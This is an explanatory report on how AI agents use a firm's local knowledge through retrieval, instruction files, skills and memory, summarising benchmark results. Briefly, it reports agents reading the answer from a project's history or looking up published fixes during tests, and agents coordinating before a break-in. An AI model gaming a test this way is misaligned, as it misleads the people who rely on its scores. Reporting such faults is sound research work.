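In all this evidence, people with local knowledge still did the work or supervised it. METR's developers chose the tasks, described them to the model and corrected the results, and the support agents decided which suggestions to send. The experiments measure how much AI adds to the work of people with local knowledge, which can be very different from what AI would achieve alone.

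Suppose Ruth's month-end takes ten hours, eight on routine entries and two on work that requires knowing the firm, such as waiting for the mezzanine count. An AI that does all the routine entries correctly would cut her time to two hours, a fivefold speedup. Without Ruth, the same AI would post the wrong stock figure every month. An AI can therefore greatly speed up a worker and still be unusable alone because it lacks local knowledge.

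The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a different AI could do the whole month-end acceptably on its own, but Ruth doesn't trust it and spends eleven hours checking every entry. A trial would record a 10 percent slowdown, even though the firm could do without her. Something like this may have affected METR's first trial, in which 75 percent of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote.

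The studies measure how the value of a person's knowledge changes when AI arrives. In early 2025, the developers in METR's study knew their work well enough that a general model did not make them faster. At the support desk, the firm's own records could supply what a newcomer would otherwise take four months or more to learn. Neither result shows a limit on what an AI could learn by reading the files or asking questions.

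Measuring the residual directly requires giving the AI an organization's real work and judging the result by the standard the organization applies to its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models this way at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and none met the group's standard for employees. The models may have failed because they didn't know how Epoch works or because of weaknesses that would show up anywhere. Separating the two would require running the same tasks with and without Epoch's own documents.

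## Giving AI a company's knowledge in writing

Researchers have run the comparison that Epoch's test lacked, but on other kinds of work. They kept the model fixed and changed only the written material it got. These experiments come closest to testing whether a copy that starts far behind Ruth, the accountant at the furniture importer, could catch up by reading.

### One question about renewals

Suppose the importer supplies hotels under yearly agreements, and the finance director asks the firm's AI assistant how many hotels renewed last quarter. The firm counts a hotel as renewed only once its deposit for the new year has cleared, which is true of 33 hotels. Most people would count the 41 that signed a new agreement. The firm's definition is in a footnote to the sales commission policy.

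To prepare for retrieval, software splits the firm's documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because whole files would soon fill the context window. It then indexes the passages, usually by storing each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Many systems add a keyword index. When the director types the question, the software computes an embedding for it too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and copies the best five or ten into the context window for the model to use in its answer.

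The closest passages here are sales emails about hotels that renewed and a quarterly report listing the 41 signatures. The commission policy never mentions hotels, and if splitting it into passages has separated the footnote from the rest, the footnote's passage contains little except a sentence about deposits. That passage might rank fourteenth, so the assistant answers 41 and cites its sources.

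The word's familiarity makes this worse. An assistant would probably look up an unexplained code, but it is less likely to look up "renewed" because it already has a meaning for the word. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (Avini and Trez, 2026) gives the similar example of a "qualified opportunity", which each sales department defines in its own way. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) argues more broadly that retrieval selects text that resembles the question, when the worker needs text that determines what to do. Newer assistants reduce the problem by searching several times and opening whole files, but they still have to suspect that the company has its own definition.

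The assistant's wrong answer can have three causes. The search may have failed to retrieve the definition from the index. The model may have had the definition in its context window but not used it, for instance because it added up a column headed "Renewed" in the sales spreadsheet instead. Or the full rule may not exist in writing. Suppose four of the 33 hotels are on a trial scheme that the sales staff never count, so the director wants 29. An assistant that finds the footnote and applies it correctly will still answer 33.

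A tester can tell these failures apart by pasting the footnote above the question. If the answer changes from 41 to 33, the search was at fault. If it stays at 41, the model is not applying the footnote. The answer 29 depends on information that is not in any document, so somebody has to ask the sales staff for it.

### Instruction files and skills

A firm can remove the search by putting the definition in text the model always receives. Coding agents, which edit and run code with little supervision, use an instruction file for this, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent software loads the file at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory that saves developers from repeating the same rules. They typically cover a project's architecture, test commands and coding conventions. One for a bioinformatics library is only 21 lines long.

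*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that they load instruction files differently. Some load an additional file when they open code in the folder it covers. Some load only the first kind of instruction file they find, and one refuses any file with text that resembles an attack. A written rule may therefore not reach the model even when it is in the right place.

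A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with templates or small programs. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full text when a task seems to need it, so a firm can have hundreds of skills without filling the context window. The importer could put one line about deposits in an instruction file. It could also write a skill for renewal reports that includes a program to count cleared deposits in the ledger, leaving the model little to misread.

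Both methods depend on someone having noticed that the firm uses a word oddly. Retrieval has the advantage because it can find a footnote that nobody thought important.

### Coding agents with and without an instruction file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files for their own use. Each agent tried each task with no instruction file, with the developers' file, and with one that an AI model generated from the code. The developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 points on average (p = 0.21), and the generated files lowered it by 2 points. Chance could explain both differences. Both kinds of file raised costs by roughly a fifth, because the agents searched and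 tested more.

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. A generated file can only repeat what is already in the code, so the developers may have added useful information that the agents could not find themselves.

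*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller test with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53 percent of attempts without an instruction file and 56 percent with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 59 percent without and 57 percent with. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

Khatri also examined attempts that came close to passing and concluded that the agents had lacked engineering skill. In one case, the correct solution renewed a login token before it expired, while the agent's version waited for a failure and then retried. Khatri classes this as a choice of design pattern. But a maintainer also knows which of two workable designs is preferred in a project, so the line between skill and local knowledge is less clear than the classification suggests.

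The clearest sign of local knowledge in Khatri's experiment is how Claude worked on opshin, a compiler. The file for opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished about 23 percent sooner with the file. These results come from only five tasks, and Codex was no faster with the file.

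Both experiments were unlikely to detect the value of local conventions, because they scored the agents with automated tests of whether the program behaves correctly. A change can pass those tests while putting code in the wrong place or breaking the house style. The earlier METR finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed a benchmark's tests suggests how much such scoring can miss. Gloaguen and colleagues had also rewritten the tasks as detailed specifications, which supplied some of what a newcomer would otherwise have to ask about. Bakal adds that open-source projects document their conventions unusually well and that models have trained on their code, two advantages that a company's private code lacks.

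### Manuals for specialist work

Written instructions helped a great deal in an experiment on more varied work. For *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks in eight fields, each with instructions, called skills, written by people who knew the work. They ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on every task, with and without the skills. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and all 18 combinations improved.

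Written guides raised scores by 28.8 points on natural science tasks and by 11.6 points on software engineering tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which covers ordinary programming far better than work such as scientific signal processing. If they are right, procedures peculiar to one company should gain even more from a written guide, because training does not cover them at all.

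The 16.6-point average overstates how much skills would help with work in general, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also required each skill to contain expertise for a whole class of problems, so an analyst could use most of them at any employer. The skills are mainly written general expertise, which a developer could put into the weights of every copy by pooled retraining. The experiment is good evidence that models can use a manual, but it does not measure how much of a job depends on local knowledge.

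Agents usually opened the skill they needed, and many failures came afterward. The software around the model affected how well it used what it had read. With skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8 percent of tasks in Google's Gemini CLI and 52.8 percent in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. Without skills, its pass rates in the two differed by only about 2 percentage points.

### When the passage is already in view

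*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, tested how well models use written knowledge when they don't have to search for it. Experts wrote 500 texts about invented or obscure subjects, such as the laws of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the text, a model solved under 1 percent of the tasks. With the whole text in the context window, ten models solved 17.2 percent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent.

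These numbers look worse than they are because an answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the average checklist has 16.6 items. If misses were independent, a model that met each item 92 percent of the time would pass only about 25 percent of the tasks. All ten models also date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

GPT-5.1 ignored something in the text in 55 percent of its failed answers and misapplied something in 62 percent (some answers did both). In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and wanted to bypass the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but the safe alternative it wrote left out the airspace request the manual required and did not fill in the drone's number or destination.

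Missing information explains very little of this. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 percent of the checklist items it examined to the task or the text, and found that only 0.4 percent could not be derived from them. Twelve methods that were more elaborate than showing the model the full text did little better. So a firm that writes everything down and solves the search problem can still get wrong answers, at least from models of that generation. Short commands seem easier for models to apply than long documents, since the coding agents reliably used uv when told to.

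In one experiment in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tested the opposite change, removing context. Professionals in 44 occupations had supplied realistic tasks from their own work, with the files needed to do them. The researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and details of the expected format. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower on the shorter prompts, and the model struggled to work out the missing context.

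A model can make up for some of the deleted details by searching the files more thoroughly, as newer models do to find the data. But it cannot find out what format a client expects unless the files happen to include an earlier report. The published result does not separate these two kinds of detail. A result that did would come close to measuring how much of the local knowledge needed for these tasks pooled retraining cannot capture.

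### Public and private code

If models do well on public code partly because they trained on it, their scores should fall on code that has never been on the internet. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) contains 731 programming tasks from public projects and 276 from startups' private code. Scale AI, which created the benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 22.7 percent on the public tasks to 17.8 percent on the private ones, and GPT-5's fell from 23.1 to 14.9 percent.

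Newer scores come from Morph (2026), a company that sells AI coding services and copied both of Scale's leaderboards in September. Three models ran under the same agent software on both sets:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |

Some older models show much larger drops, but their scores are unreliable. GPT-5, for example, now scores 41.8 percent on the public tasks and 14.9 percent on the private ones. Its private score hasn't changed since 2025, but its public score has risen by almost 19 points, apparently because Scale reran the public tasks under different settings.

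The three comparable drops are larger than the margins of error, but missing local knowledge is only one possible cause. The public solutions have long been online, so models may have trained on them, and some may have looked them up during the test. Morph describes a fault in the agent software that let models read the answer in a project's history, and one user who tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 found it happened on 21 of 100 tasks. The startups' tasks could also be harder.

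The benchmark's design is also evidence that unwritten rules did not cause the drop. People rewrote every task description, including the private ones, to specify all the details a solution needs to pass the tests, so a startup's unusual requirement would be in the prompt. The remaining explanation is the difficulty of working in unfamiliar code, which a copy might overcome by reading more of it. Running the private tasks with and without the startup's own documents would show how much written local knowledge helps.

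The comparison also leaves out the best current models. According to OpenAI, the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and Morph lists 89.9 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. Developers reported these scores themselves, and their figures are usually higher than Scale's. OpenAI has also audited the public tasks for flaws. Scale's private leaderboard had no scores for the newest models when Morph copied it, so nobody outside the labs can yet tell whether the gap between public and private code has closed.

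### Knowledge nobody has written

Search and manuals won't help with the four trial hotels until someone gets the rule from the sales staff. An AI could look for such rules by interviewing employees, studying recordings of their work, or finding patterns in their messages. Avini and Trez argue that most of what makes a firm effective is tacit knowledge that survives in chat threads, voice notes and the margins of proposals, and that software should collect it from there. They describe an early deployment at a Brazilian hospital but do not measure how much knowledge it captured or whether the staff's decisions improved.

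The support-desk study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond is still the best measurement of the gains from mining past conversations. Those gains came from general and local lessons together, though, and there were too few past chats about the rarest problems to learn from.

Inferring a rule from records is also harder for models than following a written one. In CL-bench, models solved an average of 11.8 percent of the tasks that required discovering a pattern in data or exploring a simulated environment, about 6 points below the other categories. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 percent of the tasks based on experimental data but only 16.8 percent of those based on observations, which are more like a ledger. Epoch AI describes a newer companion test, CL-bench Life, whose 405 tasks use everyday messages, fragmentary notes and records of people's activity. This test is closer to what extracting knowledge from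 a firm's correspondence would require.

Models can't replace a missing manual by writing one themselves. When Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills before starting a task, the agents' pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some of the skills contained mistakes stated confidently, and writing the skills took effort away from the task. These agents had no experience of the tasks when they wrote the skills, unlike agents that keep notes as they work.

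Employees can write down more than they usually do. At Yahoo, Bakal's employer, engineers can use 87 skills that set out the company's own procedures. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be far from the truth, and the survey had no comparison group. If the skills mainly supplied local knowledge, new staff should have benefited more than veterans. Bakal detected no difference by length of service, although one could easily go undetected in a sample of 67.

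Omissions matter too. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 instruction files, only 14.5 percent of which specified rules about security or governance. Writing also takes time. Experts spent about 20 hours on each CL-bench text, including its tasks and checklists. A firm would not need the checklists, but Ruth's employer is unlikely to spend even half that time on every procedure.

Conversation may draw out this knowledge with less effort. A salesperson asked to define "renewed" would probably give the rule about deposits and forget the trial hotels. Shown a report with 33 renewals, the same person might object at once that four don't count. Bakal describes such corrections as a burden on senior engineers, who have to keep supplying the same missing context. But corrections also draw out knowledge that people had not noticed they had, and it can be reused if something records it.

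Estimates of how much of the unwritten part these methods could recover are mostly guesses. A tester could collect questions like the director's from long-serving staff, score a copy that had read all the firm's documents, let it interview people for a week, and score it again on fresh questions. The improvement would show how much the interviews added, and the remaining gap would be closer to the part that people cannot state.

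### What the tests leave out

In *Harder than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks omit much of what makes work in organizations hard. Their example is a human resources employee who must determine some workers' official service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer depends on information from a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources conflict, some of the information is confidential, and whom the employee asks first matters because there is a deadline.

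A typical benchmark task states its objective and puts the necessary information in the prompt or somewhere the AI can access it. The AI has authority to act, and nothing else changes while it works. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118, or 23 percent, claimed to test any of the organizational conditions on their list, such as dependence on other people's work, scattered information and the question of who may decide. The benchmarks usually represented authority as a written policy and scattered information as documents to reconcile, and almost none involved work with colleagues.

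Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks, so they stand to gain if new ones are needed. The count is based on the stated coverage of benchmarks and does not show that models do badly under these conditions. The researchers themselves mention the agents that coordinated on a message board before the July break-in at Hugging Face, which suggests that models can organize joint work when they have a reason to.

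Even so, the criticism limits what the scores in this section can show. GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons, but another professional had first explained the task fully and gathered the files. The result is little evidence of how the model would perform for an employer who had done neither.

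Benchmarks can also understate what a deployed copy could do. A model taking a test generally cannot ask anyone what "renewed" means, while a copy at the importer could message the sales manager and have the answer in ten minutes. The copy would need to know, however, that the sales manager is the right person to ask and that the finance director, who owns the report, has the final word on the definition. Current scores are reasonable evidence of how well a model uses local knowledge that somebody has already collected for it, but not of how much a copy could collect on its own.

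## Whether AI agents improve over a sequence of related jobs

Ruth, the accountant at the furniture importer, learned to wait a day for the mezzanine count by posting the wrong figure twice. A copy of an AI model might also learn this rule from its own mistakes, but its weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the lesson has to be saved as text or files that the copy sees when it starts the next job. Researchers have started to measure how well this works by giving agents a series of related jobs.

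### How memory systems write, store and recall lessons

Suppose the copy posts the stock figure on the last day of the month, and the warehouse manager replies that he hasn't counted the mezzanine yet. The simplest way to keep the lesson is to leave the whole exchange in the context window. When the window fills up, products such as Claude Code summarize the older part, a step known as compaction, and the summary may omit the lesson.

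A memory system writes a shorter record and keeps it outside the model's context window. Some systems have the working model edit a page of notes as it goes. Mem0 extracts separate facts after each step, and ACE revises a "playbook" after each job. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of record: the full list of commands and their results, the useful commands alone, a paragraph on what happened and why, and a general lesson with no particulars. After the mezzanine mistake, the paragraph might record that the manager's "finished" leaves out the mezzanine. The general lesson might be to confirm that a count is complete before posting it, which is good advice at any firm but omits the fact specific to this one.

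The system also has to decide whether to add the new note alongside older ones, merge it with a similar one or overwrite an existing one. If the importer empties the mezzanine next year, the note will be out of date, and nothing will mark it as such.

When the next month-end begins, the software can load a short notepad into the context window whole. If the store is larger, it retrieves the few notes most similar to the task, usually by comparing embeddings. A search for "month-end" might return a note about the auditors and miss the one about the mezzanine.

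### Why a rising score doesn't prove learning

If the copy makes twelve posting errors in January and four in June, it may have learned something. Errors could also have fallen because the importer had fewer invoices in June or because the developer replaced the model in April.

An agent's success rate can also rise by chance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, selected 133 programming tasks that an agent without memory had failed in at least two of three attempts, so its success rate on them was at most a third. In three new attempts, still without memory, the agent solved 35.3 percent. Someone who had switched on a memory system between the two rounds could have mistaken this chance improvement for its effect.

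Agents can also look up the answers, because the tasks came from public software projects. With unrestricted web access, the agent solved 93 percent of a larger set of 344 tasks, often by retrieving the published fix. After the researchers blocked those sources, it solved 73 percent.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) runs each system through the same jobs twice, once carrying its experience forward and once, as a control, starting afresh on every job. The gain is the difference between the two scores. Anything that makes a job hard or easy for that system affects both scores, so it cancels out of the difference.

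Raw gains are hard to compare, since a system that already scores 0.9 out of 1 has little room to improve. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide by the room left:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

A system that rises from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the distance to a perfect score of 1, as does one that rises from 0.90 to 0.925.

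### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

Continual Learning Bench (a different test from CL-bench, which supplies the knowledge in a text) has six tasks. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews, such as how many electronics purchases were verified. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused, so it scores 0.6 after six queries and 0.93 after one. A wrong answer scores zero.

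The testers gave the database quirks like those real databases accumulate. A column named "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. Because the testers invented these quirks, the agent could not have learned them from pooled retraining on other databases, so a gain on this task reflects local knowledge it picked up on the job.

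After question 20, the database changes, much as a firm's systems do. Updated electronics prices appear in a new column, but the old column remains. If an agent relies on its notes and reads the old column, it gets an outdated price and no error message. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep using mistaken early assumptions even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

The other tasks are fixing bugs in two software projects, mapping radio transmitters, forecasting furniture sales, estimating patients' survival from a series of medical studies, and playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits. Averaged over all six, the results for systems built on two of the models were:

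| How the system keeps experience | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
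| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping the full history gave the best normalized gain, 25.4 percent, ahead of every dedicated memory system, but this lead is uncertain. With GPT-5.4, the full history and Mem0 tied, and the full history's figure had a margin of error of about nine points either way. Each system except Codex ran five times with experience but only once without it, and the published margins leave out the noise in that single run.

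The tasks are also short, at 12 to 120 jobs each, so most of the history could stay in the model's context. A copy that had done a firm's accounts for two years would have to compress its history or select from it, and the advantage of keeping everything might disappear.

Asawa and colleagues also looked at when the gains came. Only older lessons can help on the first job after conditions change, and the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 did best on those jobs. The full history and Claude Code gained most within a stretch of similar jobs. With GPT-5.4 and the full history, almost nothing carried over when conditions changed, so the model was in effect relearning each stretch. An employer would want an agent that both keeps old lessons and learns new ones, since the finance director's new payment limit replaces one rule and leaves hundreds of others unchanged.

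Results differed widely between tasks, which the average does not show. In the sales task, the top system was ahead of its own control run by the third job and stayed ahead. In the bug-fixing task, which most resembles software work, it gained almost nothing. Both software projects are public, and the models may have learned their layout in training, which would have left little to learn from the jobs themselves.

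The highest possible score on the database task requires answering every question without a single query, and even an analyst who knew the database perfectly would usually need one. There is also no human score to compare with, and Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, says it is still working on human baselines for some tasks. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that agents recover a quarter of the local residual.

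Nobody has posted results for newer models. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard lists the same twelve systems as the paper, with slightly different figures. The full-history system and Claude Code, both using Sonnet 4.6, now share the top gain of 24.1 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra appear on other leaderboards on the same site but not on this one, so the scores cover only models released by April 2026.

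### A bigger exam without a control run

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to office work. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 job roles, and each task is a series of five assignments in the same setting. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes throughout. In one task, the agent joins a team whose chip uses an old processor design. It works out which newer bug fixes affect the chip, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fix, prepares evidence for a security review and then writes a notice for customers.

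The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 47.7 percent of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. It had two tries at each level, with some feedback after a failure.

These figures don't isolate learning, because no run started each task without the accumulated notes. An agent that was already good at the work could clear many levels without learning anything. When the researchers allowed two tries per level instead of one, the median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 points, but this combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt. They acknowledge that measuring retained knowledge would take a matched run that resets the agent before each task.

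Pass rates along the ladder don't settle whether agents improve either. Among tasks that reached each level, the best system passed 86 percent at level one, then 66, 69, 85 and 70 percent at the next four. Longer checklists at later levels push the pass rate down, while the tasks that get that far are the ones the agent can handle, which pushes it up.

The exam's strict grading adds noise. A submission must satisfy every item on its checklist, 27 on average, and the AI grader agreed with human graders on 96.9 percent of items. If disagreements were spread randomly across items, the AI and human graders would differ on at least one item in more than half the levels, and one mistaken failure is enough to end a task.

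The exam's software allows a better experiment, in which a tester starts an agent at level four with the files that the earlier levels should have produced. Comparing this agent with one that worked through the earlier levels would show whether experience adds anything beyond the files.

### Past work on the same codebase

MemDev-Bench includes a control run and uses real tasks from public software projects. Chen and colleagues paired each later task with earlier ones from the same project, excluding any earlier task that gave away the solution. Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system recorded notes. The researchers then froze the notes and had the agent attempt the later task three times.

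The table gives results for the 133 tasks the agent usually failed, with the longest histories. A rescued task was solved only with memory, and a spoiled task was solved only without it.

| Memory | Solved | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | | |
| Claude-Mem | 42.6% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| A-Mem | 41.6% | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| Mem0 | 41.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Full record of past sessions | 39.6% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
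| Supermemory | 39.3% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| MemOS | 35.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The solved column shows almost no change for MemOS because it rescued about one task in ten and spoiled about as many. Some of the rescued and spoiled tasks are due to chance, since two runs without memory would also disagree on some tasks. But Claude-Mem rescued two and a half times as many tasks as it spoiled, and A-Mem and Mem0 each rescued nearly twice as many as they spoiled.

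Memory helped little where the agent was already competent. On a second set of 50 tasks, the agent solved 94.0 percent without notes and about 93 percent on average with notes that included unrelated work, a small difference that could be due to chance.

To separate failures caused by memory from chance failures, Chen and colleagues read the failed attempts on 76 tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory. A note had visibly contributed to 115 of these failures. The study design implies roughly 3,400 attempts on those tasks, so this happened in about 3 percent of them. Most often, the agent applied an old fix to the wrong component, sometimes after correctly identifying the files it had to change. It also relied on outdated assumptions, changed more than the task required, or kept following a note after evidence contradicted it. In general, the agents treated a note as the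 solution without checking whether it applied.

Agents with the full record of past sessions in the context window took about a third fewer steps than agents with no memory, though they didn't solve the most tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the reduction in steps to details that the shorter notes lose, such as which files the agent inspected, what it tried without success and what the tests then showed. On the harder tasks, agents with the full record processed 16 to 33 million input tokens per attempt, compared with about 6 million for agents with the memory systems.

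*SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the right note so that they did not have to find it. Each of 376 tasks had a known related earlier task, and the agent received a summary, about 217 tokens long, of how an earlier session had gone. With the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 23.4 percent of the tasks, up from 19.7 percent, and took about a fifth less time. GPT-5.3 Codex improved from 22.6 to 23.9 percent. Zhu and colleagues also report that unfiltered or wrongly chosen material helped little or did harm.

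Even these modest gains may overstate how much memory helps. By the benchmark's own count, the same set of code changes resolved both the old issue and the new one in 113 of the 376 pairs, so in those cases the summary may have contained the answer. Neither benchmark gave agents notes from a different project, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from knowing the codebase and how much from better working habits.

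### When a lesson from one job spoils another

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, measured interference between stored lessons directly. They generated short programs with nine families of bugs, such as mistakes at the boundaries of a list or in the order of results. In each of 12 rounds, the model Qwen3-Coder-Next repaired four programs, proposed a lesson of at most 360 characters, and kept it only if it improved results on separate test tasks. The researchers compared a shared memory, which supplied each lesson on every later task, with a memory sorted by family, which supplied it only when the same kind of bug came back.

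In each of eight initial runs, the shared-memory agent accepted a lesson about boundaries in round one, after the lesson passed its tests, and accepted nothing afterward. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lesson raised scores on boundary tasks by 0.398 but lowered them by 0.461 on tasks about missing values and by 0.234 on rotation tasks. Cheng and colleagues could attribute the losses to sharing because they reused repairs the model had already written and changed only which tasks received the lesson. Averaged over the run, the agent scored 0.775 with no lessons, 0.713 with the shared lesson and 0.816 when only boundary tasks received the lesson.

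In 27 further runs, where each agent could keep learning in its own way, agents sorted by family scored 0.063 higher than agents with a shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. The sorted agents kept a total of 63 lessons, none of which lowered the next score. The shared-memory agents kept 12, and six of those lowered the next score.

The sorted agents had an advantage because the testers told them which family each task belonged to. When a learned classifier chose the family instead, the average score fell from 0.848 to 0.810. On the final tasks, the model scored 0.686 when deliberately given the wrong family's lesson and 0.764 with no lesson. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.909 on the same work without lessons and 0.914 with either kind of memory, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

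Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They gave models notes collected from several coding benchmarks, always excluding the one being tested. With general lessons, GPT-5-mini's average over six benchmarks rose 3.7 points, from 52.3 to 56.0 percent. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points. On three benchmarks where the comparison was possible, notes from other benchmarks also did slightly better than a system that kept notes only from the benchmark itself.

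The two experiments gave agents different kinds of shared memory. Cheng and colleagues gave the agent one narrow rule, whatever the task. The examples in the test tasks were chosen not to reveal which rule applied, so an agent could not easily see that the boundary rule was wrong for a rotation task. Kim and colleagues gave their agents the three notes most relevant to the task out of several hundred, all deliberately written without file names or other specifics. They found that the notes had helped mostly by passing on working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing, testing a fix with a small script and respecting the required output format. Borrowed algorithms accounted for only 5.5 percent of the gains.

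Some notes also interfered with later work. Full lists of old commands, the most specific kind of note, lowered GPT-5-mini's scores on two of the six benchmarks. In one failure, the agent copied a command from an old session, but the installed version of a software library no longer accepted it. Even among the general lessons, those that revealed their source task helped less than those that didn't.

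The 3.7-point gain also rests on few tasks. Judging by the published scores, the six benchmarks had about 490 tasks, and the agent solved 18 more of them with notes than without. Seven of those 18 came from one benchmark, where the agent had solved only about one task in nine without notes. Notes plausibly help, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

These results suggest that habits can go into a common pool, while particular rules need a label showing where they apply. Sorting notes by firm is easy because each deployed copy works for an identified customer. But within the importer, the copy would still have to work out that a rule about the stock count doesn't apply to the petty cash.

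### Swapping one agent's notes for another's

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that build machine learning models benefit from experience, and whether notes from elsewhere help them as much as their own. Each agent worked through three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each, either in one continuous session or in a new session for each problem.

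All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their sessions. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led counterparts that started fresh by an average of 24 points out of 100, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions, by 7.6 points, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ended slightly behind their fresh counterparts.

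For one series of energy forecasting problems, Qin and colleagues started every session afresh and passed on only summary cards that agents had written about earlier experiments. Some agents received cards from the same series, some from an unrelated series and some none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, cards from the unrelated series improved the final results about as much as the relevant cards did, so the useful content was mostly general and pooled retraining could have supplied it. The relevant cards did change how the agents began, and three of the four models made a better first attempt with them. These results come from a single series with few repetitions.

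Stronger models had less to gain from experience both here and in the code-repair study. This is what one would expect if the lessons were general, because a better model already has them in its weights. But no model could have guessed a local fact such as that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases. On Continual Learning Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 still captured 19.5 percent of the available room for improvement, against 25.4 percent for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. If gains on local facts stayed at that level while gains on general skill vanished in newer models, the remaining benefit of experience would be mostly local knowledge.

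### Learning speed over a long job

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, measures improvement within a single job. Its 134 tasks include reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves, improving large codebases and proving theorems by computer, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. Averaged over many tasks, an agent's best score so far after time t closely follows the curve

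S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^b)

where Smax is the ceiling the agent approaches, tmid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and b sets how steep the climb is. A ceiling of 56, a halfway time of 45 minutes and b = 0.87 give about 39 points after two hours and 51 after twelve. Claude Opus 4.8 actually scored 39.0 and 51.3. The same curve gives only about 53 points after a full day, so most of the improvement comes early.

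The fit is very close, but it is weak evidence about what drives learning. Progress on single tasks stalls and then jumps, and the curve is smooth only in the average. Several other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well. The best score so far also can't fall, and it tends to rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing.

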